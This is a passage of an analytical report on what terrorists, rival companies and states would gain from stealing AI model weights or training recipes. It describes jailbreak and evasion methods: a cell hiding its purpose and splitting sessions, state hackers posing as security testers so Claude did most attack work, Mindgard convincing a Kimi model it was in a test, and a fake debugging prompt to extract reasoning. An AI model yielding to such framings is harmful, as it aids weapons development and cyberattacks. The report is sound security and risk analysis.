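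So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later, unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit but makes a very large one unlikely.

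The same analysis estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing the whole core sequence by only 1.32. That is less than the 2.7 or so that comes from multiplying 1.4 by itself for the three tasks, perhaps because people who did well at one task also tended to do well at the others.

The trial's conditions were in some ways easier than a terrorist group's. Participants had a working laboratory, ready supplies and no reason to hide, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. In other ways the trial may understate the danger. A real group could recruit a trained biologist and keep trying for years. Some AI users might have succeeded with more time, since they got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Participants also had only four hours of training in how to use the models.

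The models tested in the trial are now old, and a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models is hard to find. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

### Where developers draw the line

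Developers cannot wait for a trial of every new model, so they set thresholds for when a model needs stronger protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic describes its decision to add them for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

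Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is similar. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Most terrorist groups that tried to build a chemical or biological weapon would resemble the people in CB-1, and only a very rich group would resemble the team in CB-2.

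In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5. The company could not say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but found this much less obvious than with earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a new biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success.

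Anthropic also sells the model behind Mythos 5 to the public, as Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a sensitive biology request, they block it or pass it to a weaker model. A thief who copied only the weights would get the model without the classifiers, which is in effect Mythos 5. How much the thief gained would depend heavily on which model was stolen, since Anthropic considers its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

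The result closest to CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI models and asked each pair to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. The judges estimated that such plans would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs finished in 16 hours. The model seems to have made up for missing specialist knowledge, but every biologist already had a doctorate or equivalent expertise, and the exercise covered only planning.

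Users with less relevant expertise did worse. For its September system card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to design an agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a lot to the designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The model made errors of scale, guessed at some figures and played down real obstacles until users challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others left them in their plans. A small terrorist group might have nobody who could catch such errors.

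These judgements rest on small panels. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also notes how much the assessment depends on labour-intensive tests with people.

The wording of CB-2 has changed too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop new weapons. Under the present wording, Anthropic can say that its models may significantly help such people but still not meet the threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thinks replacing scarce experts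 is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon. The old wording is the better guide to what a terrorist group would gain, because significant help could be decisive for a group that already has some expertise.

### What a developer sees, and a stolen copy hides

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

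In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI developers and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

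In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. The classifiers limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic thinks the help was mainly clerical. With a stolen copy of the strongest model, the researcher could have used its full abilities from the first message without Anthropic knowing.

The monitoring also missed some work or deliberately allowed it. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known catastrophic weapons, and these projects involved new compounds that could have become medicines.

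A trained scientist with a plausible explanation can therefore already get a lot of help from an ordinary account, and would gain less from theft. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, and that its safeguards are likely to stop them. Stolen weights would help these users most, because a terrorist cell could ask for exactly what it wanted without inventing a medical purpose.

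The same disclosure describes a cell in northern Yemen that looks more like an armed group, though Anthropic does not call it a terrorist one. The cell used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, so its members hid the purpose of the work and split it across separate sessions. They test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. With a private copy of the model, the cell would have avoided the blocked requests, the need to hide its purpose, and the ban. It already had hardware and expertise, which a group starting from nothing would lack.

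### What was Aum Shinrikyo missing?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had more of the necessary resources than almost any other terrorist organisation. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, a fortune most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruits with science degrees from good universities. It tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died as a result. Its attacks with sarin, a chemical weapon that acts on the nerves, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and killed more than a dozen and injured thousands on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

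Even the subway attack fell far short of Aum's ambitions. The group had built a plant to make sarin by the ton but never got it into full production. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former members for the American think-tank study *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They concluded that the biological programme had failed and that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

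Aum's money and scientists were not enough, perhaps because it lacked good advice. It released a harmless strain of anthrax, and a competent adviser might well have pointed this out. The man in charge of the biological work had trained in virology and was working partly outside his field. Today's models are good at filling such gaps in expertise, as the rice exercise showed.

But Aum had other problems that advice alone would not have solved. Its chemical programme had a capable chemist and still suffered accidents and production failures. Police were closing in by the time of the subway attack, so members made the sarin in a hurry and released it crudely. The group was also strictly hierarchical, which made it hard for anyone to tell the leader, Shoko Asahara, that a project was failing. The hierarchy would not have stopped a model from reporting problems, but the September tests suggest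 that Mythos 5.1 would have started with an optimistic plan and become more realistic only when challenged, and Aum was not good at challenging plans.

Good scientific advice was therefore probably one of several things Aum lacked, more so in biology than in chemistry. A model like Mythos 5 might have corrected some of the group's worst scientific mistakes, but it could not have given the group a working factory. Nobody knows whether Aum's failed biological attacks would have caused mass deaths with better advice.

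### Hands, materials and free models

Sceptics can point to both Aum and the laboratory trial as evidence that hands-on skill and materials are the real obstacles. Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5 offer some support for this view. Chemists with access to the model produced attack plans that were plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, and the model could not solve either problem.

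However, some practical skills may be less of an obstacle than experts thought. Growing cells requires cleanliness and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Later stages were much harder, so the sceptics are right that the whole sequence is difficult. The trial also took place in a supplied laboratory, so it did not test how hard it is to get materials. Getting them is the firmer obstacle for now, because model weights do not provide them.

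A separate objection is that terrorists can already download a model that will help them. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got around the restrictions on an open-weight Kimi model in a week, mostly by persuading it that it was in a test environment. CBS News reports that the model then produced dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mindgard did not show that a novice could carry out what the model described.

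Stolen weights give a terrorist group only the abilities that free models lack, and nobody has published a good measure of that gap in biology. The gap may be substantial at the moment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But Aum's programmes lasted about five years, and free models would probably overtake a stolen model in that time. A stolen model would be most useful to a group that already had a laboratory and materials but was stuck on a problem no free model could solve.

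The gap in biology could also close without anyone working on biology. Anthropic says its research found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology, even if few of those answers concern the subject. The original's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. If its developer then publishes the weights, a terrorist group gets some of the benefit it would get from a theft.

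### Recipes small enough to use

A narrow recipe could be useful to terrorists, even though recipes generally are not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some algorithmic insights might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. For example, a group that stole a developer's unpublished method for making a general model much better at biology could apply it to a free model. Post-training for a single skill can cost only a few thousand dollars. The group would then have some of a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities without having stolen its weights.

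Specialised training can help with the kind of work that many people in the laboratory trial failed at. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make far fewer errors when analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory procedures. But the thief would also need the training data and someone who could judge whether the model's answers were right. Even OpenAI's specialists could not train gpt-oss to match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. A terrorist group with both machine-learning engineers and good biologists would be rarer than one like Aum.

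Instructions for getting better answers from an existing model would be easier to use because they require no training run. Anthropic found in tests of Mythos 5 that people got more out of the model if they had more scientific expertise or were better at drawing out its abilities. Stolen instructions could supply some of the skill at drawing out a model's abilities, but they could not add knowledge the model lacks. A group using a weak free model would therefore gain less from them than one that also had stolen frontier weights.

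## What do commercial competitors gain?

A rival developer already has most of what it needs to use a stolen recipe. It owns or rents the chips, employs people who can read the code, and has its next model planned. If the recipe cuts the compute for that model to a third, a company about to spend $1 billion on a training run saves about $650 million, and it can use the same method again on the model after that. A gang that steals such a recipe has to find a buyer, most likely a rival developer.

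The rival can also pass the method off as its own discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly detect some insights, such as a training trick that leaves no obvious signature in the model. Even a visible new method is weak evidence of theft, because developers often reach the same idea within months of each other, as they did with reasoning models. American trade-secret law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so the owner would have to show that the rival took the method, probably with evidence from inside the rival company.

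Few people inside that company need to know that a training recipe was stolen. A research manager can suggest a stolen idea in a meeting and let the team test it like any other. Stolen weights are harder to explain, because the engineers who load them onto the servers would know that their company never trained the model. Any of them might later report the theft or tell a new employer about it.

### Selling access to a stolen model

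A company that sells access to a stolen model lets anyone with an account examine it, including the owner. The owner could type in the kind of secret trigger phrase that Banerjee describes. The thief could try to remove the trigger with further training, but wouldn't know what to look for. The owner could also ask both models thousands of odd questions and compare their mistakes, since two models trained separately would rarely make all the same ones.

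With that evidence, the owner could ask a court to stop the sales and award damages. A company with offices, customers and bank accounts has much more to lose from such a lawsuit than a gang does. An American court may not be able to reach a foreign rival, but the US government can still impose sanctions on it.

The thief would also struggle to compete on price, because a large developer has the lower costs per user that Banerjee describes. The thief has saved the cost of training, but this doesn't help in a price war, because the owner has already spent that money and can ignore it when setting a price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner spends $1 to produce a million tokens, while the thief has fewer chips and spends $1.50. If the owner charges $5 and the thief offers the same model for $4, the owner can cut its price to $1.40, which still covers its running costs, while the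 thief would lose money by matching it.

The owner's margin would fall from $4 to 40 cents, so the theft could hurt the owner badly even though the thief earned nothing. The argument is also weaker when the thief has cheaper chips or electricity than the owner. A few large cloud companies might have that advantage, but they would have the most to lose in court.

The two thefts differ even more in their risk of discovery than in their price. Suppose getting caught would cost a rival $2 billion in damages and lost business. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is $200 million, so a recipe that saves $650 million is still worth stealing. It stops being worthwhile when the chance reaches about a third. If openly selling a stolen model carries a 90% chance of discovery, the model would have to earn $1.8 billion in profit to break even.

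### Uses that customers never see

Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she says that people in the field broadly consider weights the most important property for a frontier developer to protect, because a thief gets the model's abilities without paying to develop it.

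A rival's staff could privately use the stolen model to write code and run experiments, or study its architecture. They could also train it further and release it under a new name, though the architecture and any hidden marks might still reveal its origin.

For most of these uses, stolen weights add little if the rival can buy access to the model. The owner's terms may forbid competitors from using the model for some purposes, but violating those terms is much less risky than hacking the owner's servers. Stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research would add more, but the rival would have to run it on chips that it could otherwise use to train its own models.

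A rival's most valuable private use of the stolen model may be to generate as many answers as it likes and train its own model on them. The new model would have different weights, and it would probably not respond to the trigger phrase unless the phrase had appeared in those answers.

### Google's supercomputer files

In the best-documented theft by someone setting up a competitor, the stolen material was know-how for building and operating the machines on which developers train models, not weights or, strictly speaking, a training recipe. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and networking cards,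 and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming technology chief of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at work.

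Zhisuan was a competitor mainly in name. Ding was still telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, so he lacked the resources that allow an established rival to gain so much from stolen methods. Some of the material would have been hard for any start-up to use. Toner points out that stolen chip designs have limited value without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to Taiwan's TSMC. The software for coordinating chips was probably more useful, since Zhisuan could have adapted it to hardware it could buy.

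In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day short of 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. That was more than the standard range of zero to six months, but far below the maximum of ten years for each count. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

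A sentence of under a year may not deter someone who expects to found a valuable company. Companies can face more serious penalties. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can cut a business off from American suppliers and banks, which an AI developer would find hard to replace.

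### A recorder in a conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, of hiding it there. They have charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI has fired him and says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

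Nobody has shown that a competitor was behind the device, so the case is weak evidence of what competitors want. But it shows how little equipment someone needs to try to steal a recipe. According to the Justice Department's account in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), people in that room often discussed proprietary research, product plans and OpenAI's unpublished technical progress. No recorder could have captured a file of one or two terabytes, but an hour of talk at 150 words a minute contains about 9,000 words, and some valuable methods fit into a few sentences.

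The device had probably been in place for only two days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned about this kind of attack in July. They describe hidden microphones as a way to collect insights from people's conversations rather than from company storage.

An earlier break-in at OpenAI came closer to the theft of a training recipe. Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how it develops its technology.

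### Hiring someone who already knows

A competitor can learn much of this from researchers it hires, without bugging an office or breaking in. Toner says that secret methods often move between companies, and between countries, when researchers change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that something they know is a trade secret. The experts they consulted rated former employees as a risk that even the least capable attackers could exploit.

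Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other secrets of its Grok chatbot to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

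The second version of the complaint concerned something closer to a training recipe. It centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Konduparty (2026) reports that xAI accused OpenAI of wanting details of Grok's development and advanced training techniques.

Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June, and did not allow xAI to try again. She found that xAI had failed to show either that OpenAI induced Li to misuse trade secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her ruling that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

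Lin ruled that xAI's allegations were too thin to proceed, noting that xAI had alleged no facts showing that former employees used stolen information at OpenAI. The ruling leaves open whether any secrets changed hands. xAI also sued Li separately, and Li denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

The xAI case suggests that a company which recruits from a rival is fairly safe in court if it doesn't ask for secrets and keeps the rival's files off its computers. California, where many frontier developers are based, also bars most agreements that would stop staff from joining a competitor. Hiring is cheap compared with the possible savings. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher costs $350,000 a year, so ten would cost $3.5 million a year, about half a percent of the $650 million that a good recipe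 could save on one training run. The senior people who know the most would cost far more, but a company could pay them many times as much and still save money.

Hiring a competitor's researchers works well as a substitute for stealing ideas, but poorly as a substitute for stealing a complete recipe. A new employee can't legally bring the code, the training data or the records of failed experiments, and nobody can memorise tens of thousands of lines of code. One researcher may also know only part of the method. That will become more common if developers follow the central advice of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues to divide secrets so that fewer people know the whole. A Chinese company probably also finds it harder to recruit from OpenAI or Anthropic than a San Francisco company does.

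### Distillation at industrial scale

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, gives competitors a third route. Toner says that developers now commonly use it to make training data. The technique is often legitimate, as when Google distills its larger models to make its fast Gemini Flash models. American developers object when a competitor distills their models in violation of their terms of use.

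In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. Toner gives the total as over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. Spreading the exchanges across so many accounts makes each account look more like an ordinary customer.

In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further, accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with their government's knowledge, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The table shows what the agencies say each company extracted.

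| Company | Period | What it extracted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
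| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, agent functions |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and other data |

The companies reached the models partly through "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide their origin. China has publicly rejected the accusations. It also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

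Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek published R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. The broader claim has better support, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each reported distillation campaigns by Chinese companies.

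How much the campaigns helped is less clear. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Toner had testified in April that distillation probably helps Chinese developers somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She adds that distillation can replace some stages of training but cannot reproduce a whole model.

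We can't tell from the scale of the campaigns how much the competitors gained. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.3% of a ten-trillion-token training set. That is far too little for pre-training, but post-training needs much less data, and good examples of reasoning or coding can matter a lot there. The companies' persistence shows that they found the answers useful, but not how far behind they would have been without them.

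### What competitors seem to be after

The six companies mostly extracted skills that they could build into their own models, especially coding, reasoning and agentic work. The answers they collected replace part of a training recipe, the data that developers are most careful to keep secret. Some of the people distilling Claude also tried to make it reveal its intermediate reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of an Anthropic report. One prompt told the model that it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning word for word. Other distillers used frontier models to judge the answers of other models, which is useful for reinforcement learning because the developer needs a way to score each attempt.

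MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for its own software development, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. It got this benefit from a frontier model without having the weights.

This evidence fits the view that competitors want to improve their own models more than they want a copy of someone else's. But the companies may have chosen distillation because it was easy. A developer that failed to steal weights, or didn't try because of the risk, would also have turned to distillation, so we can't tell from the campaigns whether the companies would have preferred to take the weights.

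A rival that wants a model only as a teacher would save little money by stealing its weights. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, buying 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. With stolen weights, the rival could produce them for about $160,000 on the sixteen rented GPUs of the earlier example, if it kept the chips busy enough to reach the price RAND gives for inference. The $320,000 saving is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, and hardly worth the risk of prosecution or sanctions.

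A private copy would also let a thief record the model's full reasoning. Anthropic now shows users a summary instead, which is less useful for training. The thief would not need accounts that the developer could ban, and would create no unusual traffic for it to notice. The thief could also distil a model that the developer had withheld from the public, which is impossible through fraudulent accounts.

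These advantages will grow if developers get better at blocking distillation. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage (FDD, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026). Toner says company lawyers have advised limiting such cooperation for fear of breaking competition law. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful to them.

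Competitors would still have legal or less risky substitutes for theft. They can buy logs of other people's conversations with frontier models, which is hard to prevent because the original users were genuine customers. They can also learn from open-weight models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. A rival a few months behind can usually make do with such sources. One further behind, or in need of an ability found only in a withheld model, has more reason to want the weights.

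## What do states gain?

States can do more with stolen weights and recipes than any other attacker, but only if they have the chips. China has its own frontier developers and large data centres. North Korea has skilled hackers but very little computing power, so its position is closer to that of a well-funded criminal group.

A state also runs less risk of discovery than a rival company. An intelligence agency can keep a stolen model on its own machines and never sell access to it, so the owner cannot test it with a secret trigger phrase. Banerjee points out that being exposed for stealing a frontier model from the United States would harm a country's diplomatic relations. That matters more to China, whose developers still depend on foreign chips, than to North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions.

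### States with chips and states without

North Korea is limited more by access to GPUs than by money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough on paper to pay for the $1 billion training run in the earlier example. But that run needs about 160,000 GPUs for three months, and a country under sanctions could hardly rent that many without someone asking who the customer was. Running a private copy of the trillion-weight model takes only sixteen GPUs.

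Smuggling can supply enough chips to run the model far more easily than enough for the training run. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on the risks of AI, describes a network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of AI chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. They could run more than 300 copies of the model but would make up only about 3% of the cluster for the training run.

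| State | Main gain from weights | Main gain from a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Has developers and large data centres, such as China | Withheld abilities, faster AI research | Better models from the chips it has |
| Has data centres but few experienced developers | A frontier model it could not have built | Help in starting a programme, if it can hire engineers |
| Has little computing power, such as North Korea | A few private copies for hackers and scientists | Resale, or cheap post-training of a free model |

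A stolen training recipe is worth more to North Korea than to most gangs, though stolen weights would still be simpler to use. State programmers could apply a stolen post-training method to an open-weight model for a few hundred thousand dollars, judging by the cost of DeepSeek's R1. The government could also trade a full recipe to a friendly country that has the chips to train with it.

### Hacking without the developer watching

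With stolen weights, a state's hackers could use the model to search for software flaws and carry out break-ins without a developer seeing their requests. The campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 is the best reason to doubt that they need to steal anything.

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it attributes to the Chinese state was using accounts for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. They also split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six decisions per campaign. The group broke into a few of its targets.

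But the accounts also gave Anthropic a record of the group's targets and methods. Over about ten days, the company banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Exposure like this can harm a spy agency more than a few break-ins help it, and the group could have avoided it by using a private copy of Claude. But the copy would have made the same mistakes. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

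State groups have since found other ways to avoid being watched. Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked group, of running an open-weight model inside its victims' clouds (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). According to Infosecurity Magazine, another suspected Chinese hacker used Claude Code inside a network after breaking in, and reached the model through third-party relay services.

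Neither method provides the hacking skills that developers withhold from the public. Kimi K3's weak ExploitBench score suggests that a state with a stolen copy of a leading American model could find and exploit flaws that the state's own free models would miss.

A state may also benefit from a short lead for longer than a gang would, because it can save the flaws it finds for later use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the unknown flaws states find take seven years on average to detect. If a stolen model found a hundred such flaws in three months, some could remain useful long after free models had caught up. However, the seven-year figure predates models that find flaws in bulk. Anthropic gave one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders, who may now find the same flaws much sooner.

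China may soon not need to steal a model for this. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several Chinese security companies, including 360 Security Technology, claim to have models equal to Mythos. Independent tests of these claims are hard to find. 80,000 Hours says observers expect China to have an equally good model within months.

### Surveillance and weapons research

For mass surveillance, a cheap model is usually more useful than an excellent one. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that a Russia-based group, UNC5792, experimented with AI in bots that search Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. If a state used a model to read a billion 50-token messages a day, it would cost $250,000 a day at RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens. At AISI's prices for hosted open-weight models, it would cost about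 $600 a day with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $23,000 with GLM-5.2.

Free models can already translate and summarise messages, so a surveillance agency would gain little from paying more to run a stolen one. It might use a frontier model to investigate a few people in depth, which involves connecting scattered facts. For most messages, a stolen method that made inference cheaper would probably save the agency more than the weights would.

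Weapons scientists have a stronger reason to want a private copy, because they can't send classified designs to an American company's servers. But they can give those designs to an open-weight model on their own machines, so theft would again add only the capabilities that open models lack. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says the Chinese military already uses American open models.

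In biology, a stolen model may be more useful to a state than to a terrorist group. A state weapons programme has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so it can test the model's suggestions and discard the bad ones. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced teams of this kind. A small programme in a country with few good biologists would gain more than a large one, which may already employ the specialists that such a model would partly replace.

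### Stealing a model that does AI research

The most valuable weights for a state with its own developers may be those of an unreleased model that is good at AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes research five times faster, and says it could help a lagging country overtake its rivals in the race to build advanced AI.

Suppose the thief starts 6.5 months behind and the victim, already using the model, makes as much progress each month as it used to make in five. The table shows the thief's lag after six months, measured in months of research at the old speed.

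| Thief's research speed | Lag after six months | Calendar time to cover that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (no theft) | 30.5 months | 30.5 months |
| Three times faster | 18.5 months | 6.2 months |
| Five times faster | 6.5 months | 1.3 months |

Without the theft, the victim gets almost too far ahead to catch, whereas a thief who gets the full benefit is never more than about six weeks behind. To overtake the victim, who has the same model, the thief would also need more chips, fewer precautions or better ideas. Aschenbrenner thinks China might have more chips and take fewer precautions, since it could build data centres faster than the United States and might skip safety work in a race.

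The middle row of the table is more realistic for a country short of chips. Faster research produces more ideas to test, and testing them takes computing power, which the copies of the stolen model also use. Meanwhile, the victim would be training an even better model. Banerjee's factor of five is invented, and his argument depends on a developer keeping such a model to itself long enough to make stealing it worthwhile.

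The more AI research a country already does, the more it gains from using stolen weights this way, much as a recipe is more useful to a country with more computing power. North Korea does little frontier research, so it would gain little. It could run the model, but it has no chips to run the experiments the model would design, so it would get more from having the model write attack code.

A country could also use the stolen model to train others. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers distil a stolen internal model into smaller, cheaper ones. The developers would get some of the stolen model's abilities without the chips needed to train or serve a model as large.

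### A recipe for a country short of chips

RAND's main example of better methods making up for scarce chips is DeepSeek. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credit this at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models.

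The budget comparison depends on whether it includes spending on servers. DeepSeek V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, far less than GPT-4's, but SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. A country that stole DeepSeek's methods could not have repeated its success with $5.6 million and no data centre.

DeepSeek shows what a state might gain from a good training recipe, but it is not evidence that anyone stole one. The company developed many of its own methods. American agencies accuse it of distilling American models, which is different from breaking into a developer's network.

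How much a stolen recipe would help China depends on how far behind it is. Across dozens of tests, Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in summer 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then publicly available from OpenAI and Anthropic. But both companies have had stronger models that the public couldn't use.

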